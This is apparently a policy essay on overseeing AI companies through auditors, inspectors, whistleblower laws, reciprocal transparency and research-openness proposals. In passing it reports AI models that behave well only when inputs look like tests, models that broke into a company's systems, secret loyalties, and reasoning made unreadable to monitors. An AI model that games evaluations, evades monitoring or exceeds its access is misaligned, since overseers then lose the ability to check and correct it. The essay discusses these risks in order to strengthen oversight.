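The PCAOB can fine firms, bar individuals from the profession or revoke a firm's registration. Its largest fine, $25 million in 2024, went to KPMG's Dutch firm after widespread cheating on internal training exams. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects or on yearly votes in Congress for money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget.

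The board's inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the ones they examine are not typical. An audit opinion can also be correct even when the auditor gathered too little evidence to support it.

Some countries refused to let American inspectors in, which made it possible to compare auditors who could be inspected with those who couldn't. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting professor, found in 2016 that auditors in countries that allowed inspections were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. They were apparently more willing to report bad news when someone might check their work. The countries differ in other ways too, but this is some of the best evidence that inspecting auditors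 improves audits.

The inspectors have also had a serious leak. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, some through former PCAOB employees the firm had hired. They then reviewed and improved the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and cheating on training exams. The leak resembles the earlier illustration, in which a list of planted cases got out. AI evaluators and their inspectors would recruit from an even smaller group of people than audit firms and the PCAOB do.

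The PCAOB is not secure either. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to dismiss the board's members at will, and the SEC has since replaced its leaders several times. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept the proposal out of that year's budget law. That July, the SEC's chairman asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to leave. The SEC cut the board's budget by about 9% and then, in January 2026, appointed a retired partner of the accounting firm EY as the board's new chairman.

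The PCAOB's method would suit AI better than repeating every test, because an inspector could check whether an evaluator had enough evidence to call a model safe. Evaluators would have to preserve their notes and supporting evidence, including anything the company had redacted. The lack of standards is a harder problem. Accounting inspectors compare an audit with detailed, long-established standards, but none yet exist for judging whether an AI model is misaligned.

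### Proposals for AI auditors

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, an auditor works for a limited time and takes much of what the company says on trust. Higher levels require more access and less trust. At the highest level, auditors would check continuously and be able to detect active deception by the company, which might be necessary for an international treaty. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

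A published level would show customers how much an audit proves, which the accord does not. Someone would still have to confirm that an auditor worked at the level it claims. Brundage has suggested that insurers and investors could demand audits even if no law required them, but they too would have to know which auditors to trust.

As introduced in 2025, California's bill SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI developers. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits, and so a reason to take part. But developers could have chosen their certifier, so lenient certifiers might have attracted more business, as in Gujarat before the experiment. The state would have had to withdraw licences from lax certifiers to prevent this. The bill did not pass that year. The legislature did pass an AI safety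 law, SB 53, in September 2025, after removing a requirement for yearly audits.

The government could also do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release and leave other checks to private assessors. The institute notes that the private assessment industry would have to be built from scratch. It argues that government assessors could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers.

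Government assessors would not compete for the companies' business, but they would be less independent of politicians, as the White House showed when it removed CAISI's head and paused its publications. The framework also lets a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline, so an administration could weaken the system by understaffing the agency. Private evaluators under a public inspector therefore seem the better choice in the United States, provided the inspector has its own funding.

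Amodei compares evaluators based inside AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Both have inside access, but a bank can't send its supervisors away, and the supervisors can make the bank change its practices. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

### Cost, scarce experts and dependence

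The cost of an audit is probably a minor problem for the companies that signed the accord. METR's study of Anthropic took one person's work for about half a year, not counting Anthropic's own staff time. Cost matters more for small developers, and Desai wants the requirements to match the risk so that audits don't become too expensive for them. A developer whose models are well behind the most capable ones could reasonably have a shorter audit than OpenAI.

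Expertise is harder to find, especially with six companies looking for auditors at once. Accounting firms are starting to supply some of it. Desai describes a new service that combines an ordinary security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Such firms can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they may not recognise a model that behaves well only when its inputs look like a test.

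The EU's 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent evaluations of the riskiest models but excuses a company that has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. This exception is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help reduce that shortage. A regulator could ask for proof of the search and send an evaluator of its own.

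A small field also makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably force METR to withdraw from such evaluations. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But evaluators with friends at a company could be blunt about the company's evidence and still trust its staff too readily, and published reviews wouldn't reveal that.

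Under Anthropic's own standard of independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Its other evaluators include the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which has also partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. Accenture is large enough not to depend on this income, but American rules for financial auditors forbid most such business relationships with a client. The accord has no equivalent rule, so each company can decide which relationships to accept.

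The oldest objection to auditors is that the companies they audit pay them. METR avoids this problem by refusing the companies' money, but it still needs their permission for access, and it has acknowledged that this influenced some of its judgment calls at OpenAI. Paying auditors from pooled fees and assigning them at random, as in Gujarat, would prevent a company from choosing its auditor, but only if the company were also legally required to admit whoever the regulator sent.

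## Whistleblowers inside companies and agencies

The employee who wrote a record can point it out to an auditor who wouldn't otherwise know to ask for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers partly because insiders can reveal more about an AI company than it chooses to disclose.

Employees are best placed to expose concealment, because a company that buries a bad safety finding needs the people who produced it to stay silent. They can also report a failure to look if they saw an alarm that their managers ignored. They are less likely to catch misuse, since someone who reads a former partner's chats will probably do it alone. They would reveal a secret loyalty only if someone who knew about it was willing to talk. Insiders also can't report what none of them has noticed, such as the break-ins by Anthropic's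 models before July 2026.

### The channel for intelligence staff

A 1998 law gives US intelligence employees and contractors a lawful way to tell Congress about classified wrongdoing:

1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.
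4. If the inspector general doesn't pass it on, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

An intelligence employee's complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress. A disagreement about policy doesn't count. The executive branch can also hold up a complaint before it reaches Congress. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the definition. Congress received the complaint only after the inspector general told its intelligence committees that it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

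The 1998 law did not forbid retaliation. Later rules do, but intelligence staff generally have to complain within the executive branch and cannot sue.

These rules also affect the government's review of AI models. Most federal employees, presumably including CAISI's, can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety under the Whistleblower Protection Act, but it excludes the NSA, whose director decides which models the review covers. An NSA analyst who thought the agency had badly underestimated a model would have to use the intelligence channel, where officials might dismiss the complaint as a policy disagreement.

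### Edward Snowden

Snowden worked for an NSA contractor. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents he had given to journalists, starting with a FISA court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' call records every day. US prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, under which defendants cannot argue that a disclosure served the public. He has lived in Russia since.

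Snowden's critics say he should have used the lawful channel. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he had never taken his concerns to any oversight official. Snowden says he raised them with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA said it had found no record of any complaint. It released one email, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a law.

Snowden had reason to distrust the official channel for complaints. Contractors had little protection from retaliation until Congress extended whistleblower protections to them in 2018. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, had complained about the agency's programmes to inspectors general and congressional staff, and had also spoken to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, but their case collapsed and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour.

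Even a well-protected complaint would probably have achieved little, because the lawful channel leads to the intelligence committees, which already knew about the phone records programme. Such a channel is much more useful when the people who receive the complaint don't yet know about the problem.

The leaked Verizon order gave the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, the proof of surveillance that the plaintiffs challenging Section 702 had lacked. With that proof, the group sued over the phone records and won on appeal in May 2015, a month before Congress ended the bulk collection and reformed the FISA court. In 2020 another appeals court also found the programme illegal, though it upheld the convictions in the case before it.

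Snowden took far more than he needed to expose the programme. The Verizon order was only a few pages long, and it was enough to start the lawsuit. The House committee put the total he took at about 1.5 million documents and said most concerned military and intelligence matters unrelated to anyone's privacy. Snowden disputes its account, and much of the evidence about the damage is still classified.

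### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can silence staff by contract. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from ever criticising the company, or even acknowledging the ban. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), according to the passage Willison (2024) quotes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

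Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it (statement in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Within a week of the Vox report, the company promised former staff in writing that it would not cancel their equity (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)). Quartz reported that OpenAI also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless both sides had promised not to criticize each other. The threat may have kept people quiet for years, even if OpenAI never carried it out.

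In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about broad confidentiality agreements. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

More recent disputes concern dismissals. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In June a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company, claiming that it had fired him just before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim argues in the lawsuit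 that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". His lawyers probably chose this wording because California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal acts but not of other dangers.

### New laws for AI companies

California and the European Union have since created routes for AI employees, and Congress is considering one.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Office's reporting tool | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
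|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents | Anyone with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or violations of the act's transparency rules | Violations of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", or weak security around advanced AI |
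| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who can act | The AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone at the company who can act |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Open since November 2025 | Not yet law |

California sets a high threshold for protecting whistleblowers. A "catastrophic risk" must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The OpenAI employees who wanted to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter would not have qualified, because the danger came from a person with a gun and the company's silence probably broke no law, though the federal bill might have covered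 them.

SB 53 is more useful against concealment. The largest developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee can report a violation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. These developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief directors every quarter, excluding any director the report accuses. An employee who sues over retaliation must show only that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. These standards of proof would help in disputes like the one over OpenAI's safety executive, where the two sides give different reasons for the dismissal.

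LawAI also finds several weaknesses in the act. It excludes contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for one with over $500 million in revenue. Companies can often work out who sent an anonymous report, and the act does not forbid them from trying. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection.

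The EU's AI Act whistleblower tool lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. The AI Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and normally to describe its follow-up within three months. Confidentiality was the main safeguard during the tool's first eight months, because legal protection from retaliation was not due to cover all reports under the AI Act until August 2, 2026 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

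The federal bill has made little progress. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and 22 groups later endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed it still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider its best chance of a vote. If it doesn't pass before the new session in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

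### What secrecy still blocks

SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, employees could not sign away their rights, and a company that punished them would owe double back pay. Neither measure expressly protects someone who goes to a journalist, but EU law does in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

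Trade secrets are a further obstacle. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal them in confidence to an official or lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a dangerous but legal training method can't rely on it.

Whistleblowers have even less protection when the information is classified. The federal bill protects only "lawful" disclosures, so it would not help an employee who gave secrets to someone without clearance. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An AI company's employee who learned that officials were misusing a secret review would therefore have few safe ways to report it.

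SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators. The federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower, and METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, so the bill would apparently not stop a company from punishing METR's staff by ending their access.

### Hiding who reported

Most of these laws help whistleblowers after someone has retaliated against them. An authority can also discourage retaliation by making it hard to tell who reported. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this with an authority, a suspect who may do wrong, and an insider who would know about it. The suspect can see whether the authority investigates but not whether the insider reported, and threatens to punish the insider if an investigation starts.

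If the authority investigates only when someone reports, every investigation reveals that the insider reported. A suspect can then frighten the insider into silence by threatening to retaliate, and never has to carry out the threat because no investigation follows.

In a hypothetical example, an inspector oversees 100 teams at AI companies, each with one insider, and 20 insiders report. If the inspector investigates only those 20 teams, each manager under investigation can be sure that the insider talked. If the inspector instead investigates ten of those teams and ten of the other 80, a manager under investigation can be only 50% sure, but ten reports are not investigated.

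A ruthless manager might punish the insider anyway, but this also hurts the manager, who may lose a good employee or face a lawsuit. In an example from Chassang and Padró i Miquel, the suspect gains 5 from wrongdoing and loses 10 if investigated. Each unit of punishment takes 1 from the insider and 20 from the suspect. When the suspect is guilty, the insider gains 4 from an investigation that follows a report and 1 from any other investigation.

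If the authority investigates half of all reports, the suspect gains nothing by letting the insider report, because 0.5 × 10 = 5, and can profit only by silencing the insider. Let q be the chance of an investigation without a report, and r the punishment the suspect threatens. The insider stays silent once r is high enough that 0.5 × (4 − r) is less than q × (1 − r). The suspect then loses q × (10 + 20r) on average.

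| Chance of an investigation without a report (q) | Punishment needed to silence the insider (r) | Average cost to the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 6% | 4.4 | 5.9 |

At 6%, the suspect would lose more by silencing the insider than the 5 it gains from wrongdoing, so it does better to behave. The threshold is about 5.2% and would rise only to about 5.4% if the authority investigated every report, so an authority that receives warnings about dangerous AI models would have little reason to ignore half of them.

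A lack of complaints is also weak evidence of good conduct. Chassang and Padró i Miquel use the same model to prove that, under any single policy of this kind, a given number of reports is compatible with any level of wrongdoing. California's attorney general must publish yearly figures on AI whistleblower reports from 2027, and a low number could mean that companies behave well or that their staff are afraid. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise authorities to first give insiders enough cover to complain, then investigate more often while keeping the ratio between the two rates the same. A fall in complaints is then better evidence of a fall in wrongdoing.

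Random inspections of AI companies would protect whistleblowers as well as find violations, but only if the inspector asked for broad sets of records. If only two people have seen a certain test result and the inspector requests it by name, the company will know whom to suspect. Its access logs may even show which of them opened the file last. The inspecting authority also needs the power to investigate without first receiving a report. LawAI doubts that California's attorney general has a clear mandate to act on a danger that involves no violation of the law.

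### False reports, leaks and courage

Hiding the source also protects liars. The simple version of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model assumes that no insider gains from an investigation of an innocent person. When they drop that assumption, stronger protection for the source can produce more false accusations. Honest employees can be wrong too, since they may not know that another team has already fixed the problem. An inspector with access to the records can check such a claim before it harms anyone, which a journalist often can't do.

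A leak can also reveal too much. An employee who wanted to prove that a model had broken into a company's systems might publish a transcript that includes a working method of attack. A trusted official channel reduces this risk because it gives people less reason to go to the press.

A single employee can still have a large effect. In September 2026, senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But few people will risk $2 million, as Kokotajlo did, or exile, as Snowden did. Automation may also leave fewer people to notice and report problems.

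## Reciprocal transparency: letting the watched watch back

Under reciprocal transparency, people can routinely watch those who watch them, so outsiders can learn what monitors are doing without relying on a whistleblower to take a personal risk. David Brin, a science fiction writer with a doctorate in physics, made the best-known case for it in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*.

### Brin's two cities

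In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his book, Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can view any street camera on a wristwatch, and the police are on camera too. Citizens can look into the camera control room to check that officers are watching only for violent crime.

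Brin thinks people will have to choose between these cities because no law can keep the cameras away. The devices keep getting smaller and cheaper, and the rich, the powerful and the police will have them whether or not the law allows it. People can still decide who gets to look. Brin values privacy, but he regards it as a product of liberty, and he thinks liberty depends on holding the powerful to account.

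He also argues that openness can protect privacy. Diners in a restaurant rarely stare at one another, partly because the other person would notice. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, people could poke holes in them and spy unseen.

Brin's argument fits street cameras better than chatbots. A street camera records what any passer-by could see, but people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Even in Brin's open city, homes are off limits, and a private chat is more like a home than a street. Surveillance of chats is also easier to prevent, because a company can choose not to keep them. The open control room best suits AI monitoring of all his proposals, because the public could see how reviewers behave without seeing what users wrote.

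### Recording from below

Steve Mann, an engineer who builds wearable computers, popularised the word "sousveillance" for people recording the organisations that watch them. *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) forms the word from the French for "below" and "to watch". The paper's best-known example is George Holliday's 1991 video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. A state jury convicted none of the officers, but a federal jury convicted two of them in 1993.

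In 2001 Mann and his students wore cameras into shops in a large Canadian city to see how staff would react. Staff objected most in places that had many cameras themselves, such as casinos and jewellery shops. They objected less when the wearer seemed to be following a remote boss's orders. One record shop owner said the dark ceiling domes, a type that often hides cameras, were light fixtures. These were performances without a control group, so they illustrate a double standard more than they measure it. Mann and colleagues worry that if everyone records everyone, the result may only serve those who already have power.

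A customer can film a security guard, but a ChatGPT user has no similar way to record the person reading their chat. Users can keep copies of their own conversations, which might help someone like the Brazilian farmer, whose lawyer says investigators received only half of the exchange. The company holds the record of who opened a chat, so users can see it only if the company or a law gives them access.

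### Schneier's objection and Brin's reply

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) objects that equal disclosure does not help when people have unequal power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list, but seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power.

Schneier compares existing power to an exponent that determines how much someone gains from new information. Suppose a person who learns *n* facts gains *n*ᵖ units of power, where *p* is 1 for a citizen and 2 for an official. If each learns ten facts about the other, the citizen gains 10 units and the official gains 100, so an equal exchange of information widens the gap between them.

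An AI company that reads a user's chats can ban the user or call the police, but a user who learns the name of the person who reviewed them can do little with it, except perhaps harass the reviewer.

Schneier does support openness that lets people watch those who hold power over them. He describes a 17-year-old murder suspect in New York who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. A detective had denied under oath that he questioned the boy. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered a sentence of seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

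Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replies that secrecy helps the powerful even more than openness does. Citizens can also pool their power in unions and campaign groups, and set one elite against another. He expects that the powerful would decide who is powerful enough to deserve scrutiny, and would exploit every exception.

Brin overstates his case when he writes that judges throw out the charge every time police arrest someone for recording them. Most federal appeals courts have recognised a right to record the police in public, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. In a later talk, the Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, Brin called for "transparency aimed upward at the elites", which is close to Schneier's position.

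Schneier is right that an individual gains little by trading secrets with an institution, so AI users should not have to give up privacy to see how companies monitor them. Brin is right that people can act together on what they learn. One user who finds an odd entry in an access log can do little, but a campaign group that collects a thousand such entries might find a pattern and sue. Brin also asks who counts as powerful, and for AI monitoring the answer is fairly simple, because the duty to be visible can apply to anyone with privileged access, whatever their rank.

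### Open Skies and New START

Reciprocity is easier when each party can refuse to continue. Military rivals have let one another inspect their forces on this basis for decades.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, 34 countries let one another fly unarmed planes over their territory to photograph military sites. Each country had to accept flights up to a yearly quota, and could make no more than that number itself. The quota was 42 for the United States, and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. The visitors gave at least 72 hours' notice. The host's officers could inspect the plane and its cameras, fly on board, and get a copy of the pictures. Other members could buy copies too. The treaty limited how sharp the pictures could be, so that a country could tell a tank from a truck without learning much more.

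New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and launchers every six months, and each could make 18 inspections a year. An inspection of a missile base worked as follows:

1. The inspectors arrived in the country and only then named the base they wanted to see.
2. The host stopped moving missiles at that base and told the inspectors how many warheads each one carried.
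3. The inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened it.
4. They counted the warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

Both arrangements broke down when a government no longer wanted them. The United States accused Russia of restricting Open Skies flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, restricted some Russian flights in return, and left in November 2020. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures to the United States, did not get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021. The other members kept the treaty.

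New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The United States then withheld its own data to press Russia to return, but Russia did not return. In January 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The treaty expired in February 2026.

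The inspections lasted as long as they did because the United States and Russia each wanted about as much information as they had to give. Each could also check the other's statements through site visits and satellite images. The threat that the other side would stop sharing gave each government a reason to cooperate, but only while it valued the information it received. Once Russia cared less about American data, retaliation left both countries knowing less.

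Large AI companies could meet these conditions with one another, since each has secrets and would like to know whether its rivals are cutting corners. A hospital group that buys thousands of subscriptions might also refuse to sign unless it can see who opens its staff's chats. An ordinary user has much less leverage, because a company will hardly notice one cancelled account, so most users would need a law in place of the threat to cancel.

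### Telling users that someone read their chats

The simplest form of reciprocity would be to notify users when a person reads their conversations. Companies already promise to notify users of some outside requests for their data. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users before disclosing their data in a civil lawsuit, where legally possible and appropriate. Anthropic tells users about government requests unless it believes the law forbids doing so or there is an emergency. These promises do not cover reading by the companies' own staff.

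In Estonia, people can log in to a state website to see which government agencies have looked up their data, with exceptions for some police work, and patients can see who has opened their health records. An AI company could similarly show each user the date someone opened one of their chats, that person's role, the reason and the outcome. The company could hide the person's name from the user but make it available to an inspector.

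Immediate notice would be dangerous when a user is planning violence, because the user might destroy evidence or move to another chatbot. Since 1968, US wiretap law has required judges to notify people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the order ends, unless there is good cause to wait. As a compromise, a company could follow the same timetable and have someone outside its safety team decide on any longer delay.

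Notices telling users that someone has read their chats would help most against snooping. An employee who wants to read a former partner's chats would know that the partner will find out. But a notice might also frighten an innocent person who had described suicidal thoughts or written violent fiction, and that person might then stop asking for help. Careful wording would reduce this harm but probably not remove it.

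### Counting government requests and staff access

People who never receive a notice can still learn how common access is if companies publish counts. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish counts of government requests. The figures in brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data, where it has published that number.

| Type of request | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
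|---|---|---|---|
| Content, such as prompts and answers | 75 (62) | 146 | 2 (2) |
| Other data, such as names and payment details | 224 (146) | 620 | 20 (7) |
| Emergency | 10 (1) | 28 | 0 |
| US national security | 0–249 | Not in the summary figures | 0–99 for all of 2024 |

Government requests for chatbot data are growing quickly. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 13 requests for content and 57 for other data, and both figures rose about elevenfold in a year and a half. Anthropic reported no requests for the first half of 2025. When it updated its Transparency Hub in July 2026, the latest report listed was still the one for late 2025.

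The national security figures reveal very little because US law lets companies report these requests only in broad ranges. A company that wants to use a narrower range must wait longer to publish. OpenAI reported 0–249 requests for half a year, which could mean none or more than one a day. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost its appeal in 2023.

More detailed categories would make the other figures more useful. Apple separates requests into categories such as devices, accounts and financial identifiers, and sorts US requests by type of legal process. AI companies could separately count reverse searches, such as requests to identify everyone who typed a certain prompt, because one such request may expose many innocent people. Google has traditionally published company-wide figures, which do not show how many requests concerned its Gemini chatbot.

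OpenAI's voluntary referrals to the police are not in the table, because no government requested them. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans, so its promised safety report may not fill this gap. Anthropic, which does publish its ban numbers, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. That suggests a fair number of mistakes, although users with good grounds are probably more likely to appeal.

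Neither set of figures covers how often staff read chats. Useful figures would include how many chats people opened, how many accounts were involved, what share led to action, and how many searches were improper. They would also need a stable definition of "opened". The FBI's counts of searches for Americans fell partly because the bureau changed how it counted, and an AI company could lower its figure by showing reviewers a summary instead of the chat. Outsiders would need some proof that the counts are true.

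### Publishing the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, but much less on how their monitors should behave. OpenAI has outlined how it detects risky conversations and what it may do about them. Publishing the full details could help people evade detection, because they would know exactly which phrases to avoid.

This objection applies to the software's filters much more than to the rules for staff. A company could keep its filters secret and still publish who may read a chat, who approves a referral and how long it keeps the record. It could also publish invented cases with the decision staff should reach in each. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, people would have understood OpenAI's threshold far better from such examples than from the words "imminent and credible".

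When a company publishes its rules, outsiders can compare its conduct with them. Users spotted the February 2025 edit to Grok's instructions because xAI had let them read those instructions. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* describes similar proposals for safety research, under which companies would publish detailed test results, disclose dangerous new abilities as soon as they find them, and explain what risks they expect in the coming months. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complains there that companies evaluate their own work.

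### Total research transparency

The most radical proposal is *AI 2040 Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. It describes a deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI so that neither has to rush. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-writer of the plan who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox that its second principle, after buying time, is "total research transparency."

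Under this principle, almost all code, experiments and training runs at leading AI projects would be public. Research would take place in special data centres, where Chinese and American monitoring equipment would record it. Anyone could pay for computing time and run the same experiments as a company's researchers. The weights, activations and some training data would stay inside the data centres, and nobody, including the company's staff, could view them directly.

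To protect the weights, the plan would limit data leaving each research centre to about one megabyte a second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to send at that rate. The limit would only delay a thief, but the thief would have to outbid everyone else for the whole connection and hide the weights in data that the public could inspect.

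The AI Futures Project also considers more secretive arrangements. Its estimates of how much would leak are very rough, and it says security experts could improve on them.

| Arrangement | What the public sees | What auditors from both governments see | Share of algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all research | The same, plus checks on the data centres | 67% |
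| Filtered transparency | Reports with sensitive parts removed | Research inside secure data centres | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models, but almost nothing about the research | The same research, but auditors cannot leave or send information out | 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | No such research to see | Records of computing power, and the sites themselves | None, because there would be no new ones |

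The main argument for the most open arrangement is that it would lead to better decisions. Regulators now depend heavily on experts who work for the companies they regulate. If the research were public, independent scientists and rival companies could point out mistakes in both the companies' safety claims and the regulators' judgments. During the dispute over Fable 5, outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had overreacted or Anthropic was playing down a real danger. Public access to the evidence might have settled the question.

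Openness would also change what companies want to research. Many researchers hope that models will keep reasoning in readable text, because people can then monitor it. But each company has a reason to explore faster methods that would make the reasoning unreadable, in case a rival does so first. If openness let competitors copy such a method immediately, developing it would bring little advantage. Public records of training would make it harder to give a model a secret loyalty.

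A METR evaluator writing on Planned Obsolescence describes what outsiders lose without this access. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers to METR's questions, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss the full evidence. Once the group could talk to others, new considerations came up. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

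The strongest reason for doubt is security. A published training method would help a secret project, and someone could use it to build a model without safeguards. A secret project would still need many chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. The remaining 1.5% would be much more dangerous if anyone could look up the best way to use them. The plan would therefore slow the discovery of new algorithms, so that there is less to leak.

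Competition is another obstacle. Companies would lose trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. If only one company published its research, it would help its rivals and receive nothing in return, so the proposal makes sense only if an agreement binds all the leading developers. Public scrutiny might also discourage some safety research, because companies could avoid tests that might embarrass them.

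An agreement between the United States and China would come fairly close to the conditions that made arms inspections work. Each country would have much to hide and much to learn, and its auditors could visit the other's data centres. But leaving would be more tempting than under Open Skies. Photographs of a missile base go out of date, but a country that left Plan A would keep every algorithm it had learned, even if the other side stopped sharing new research.

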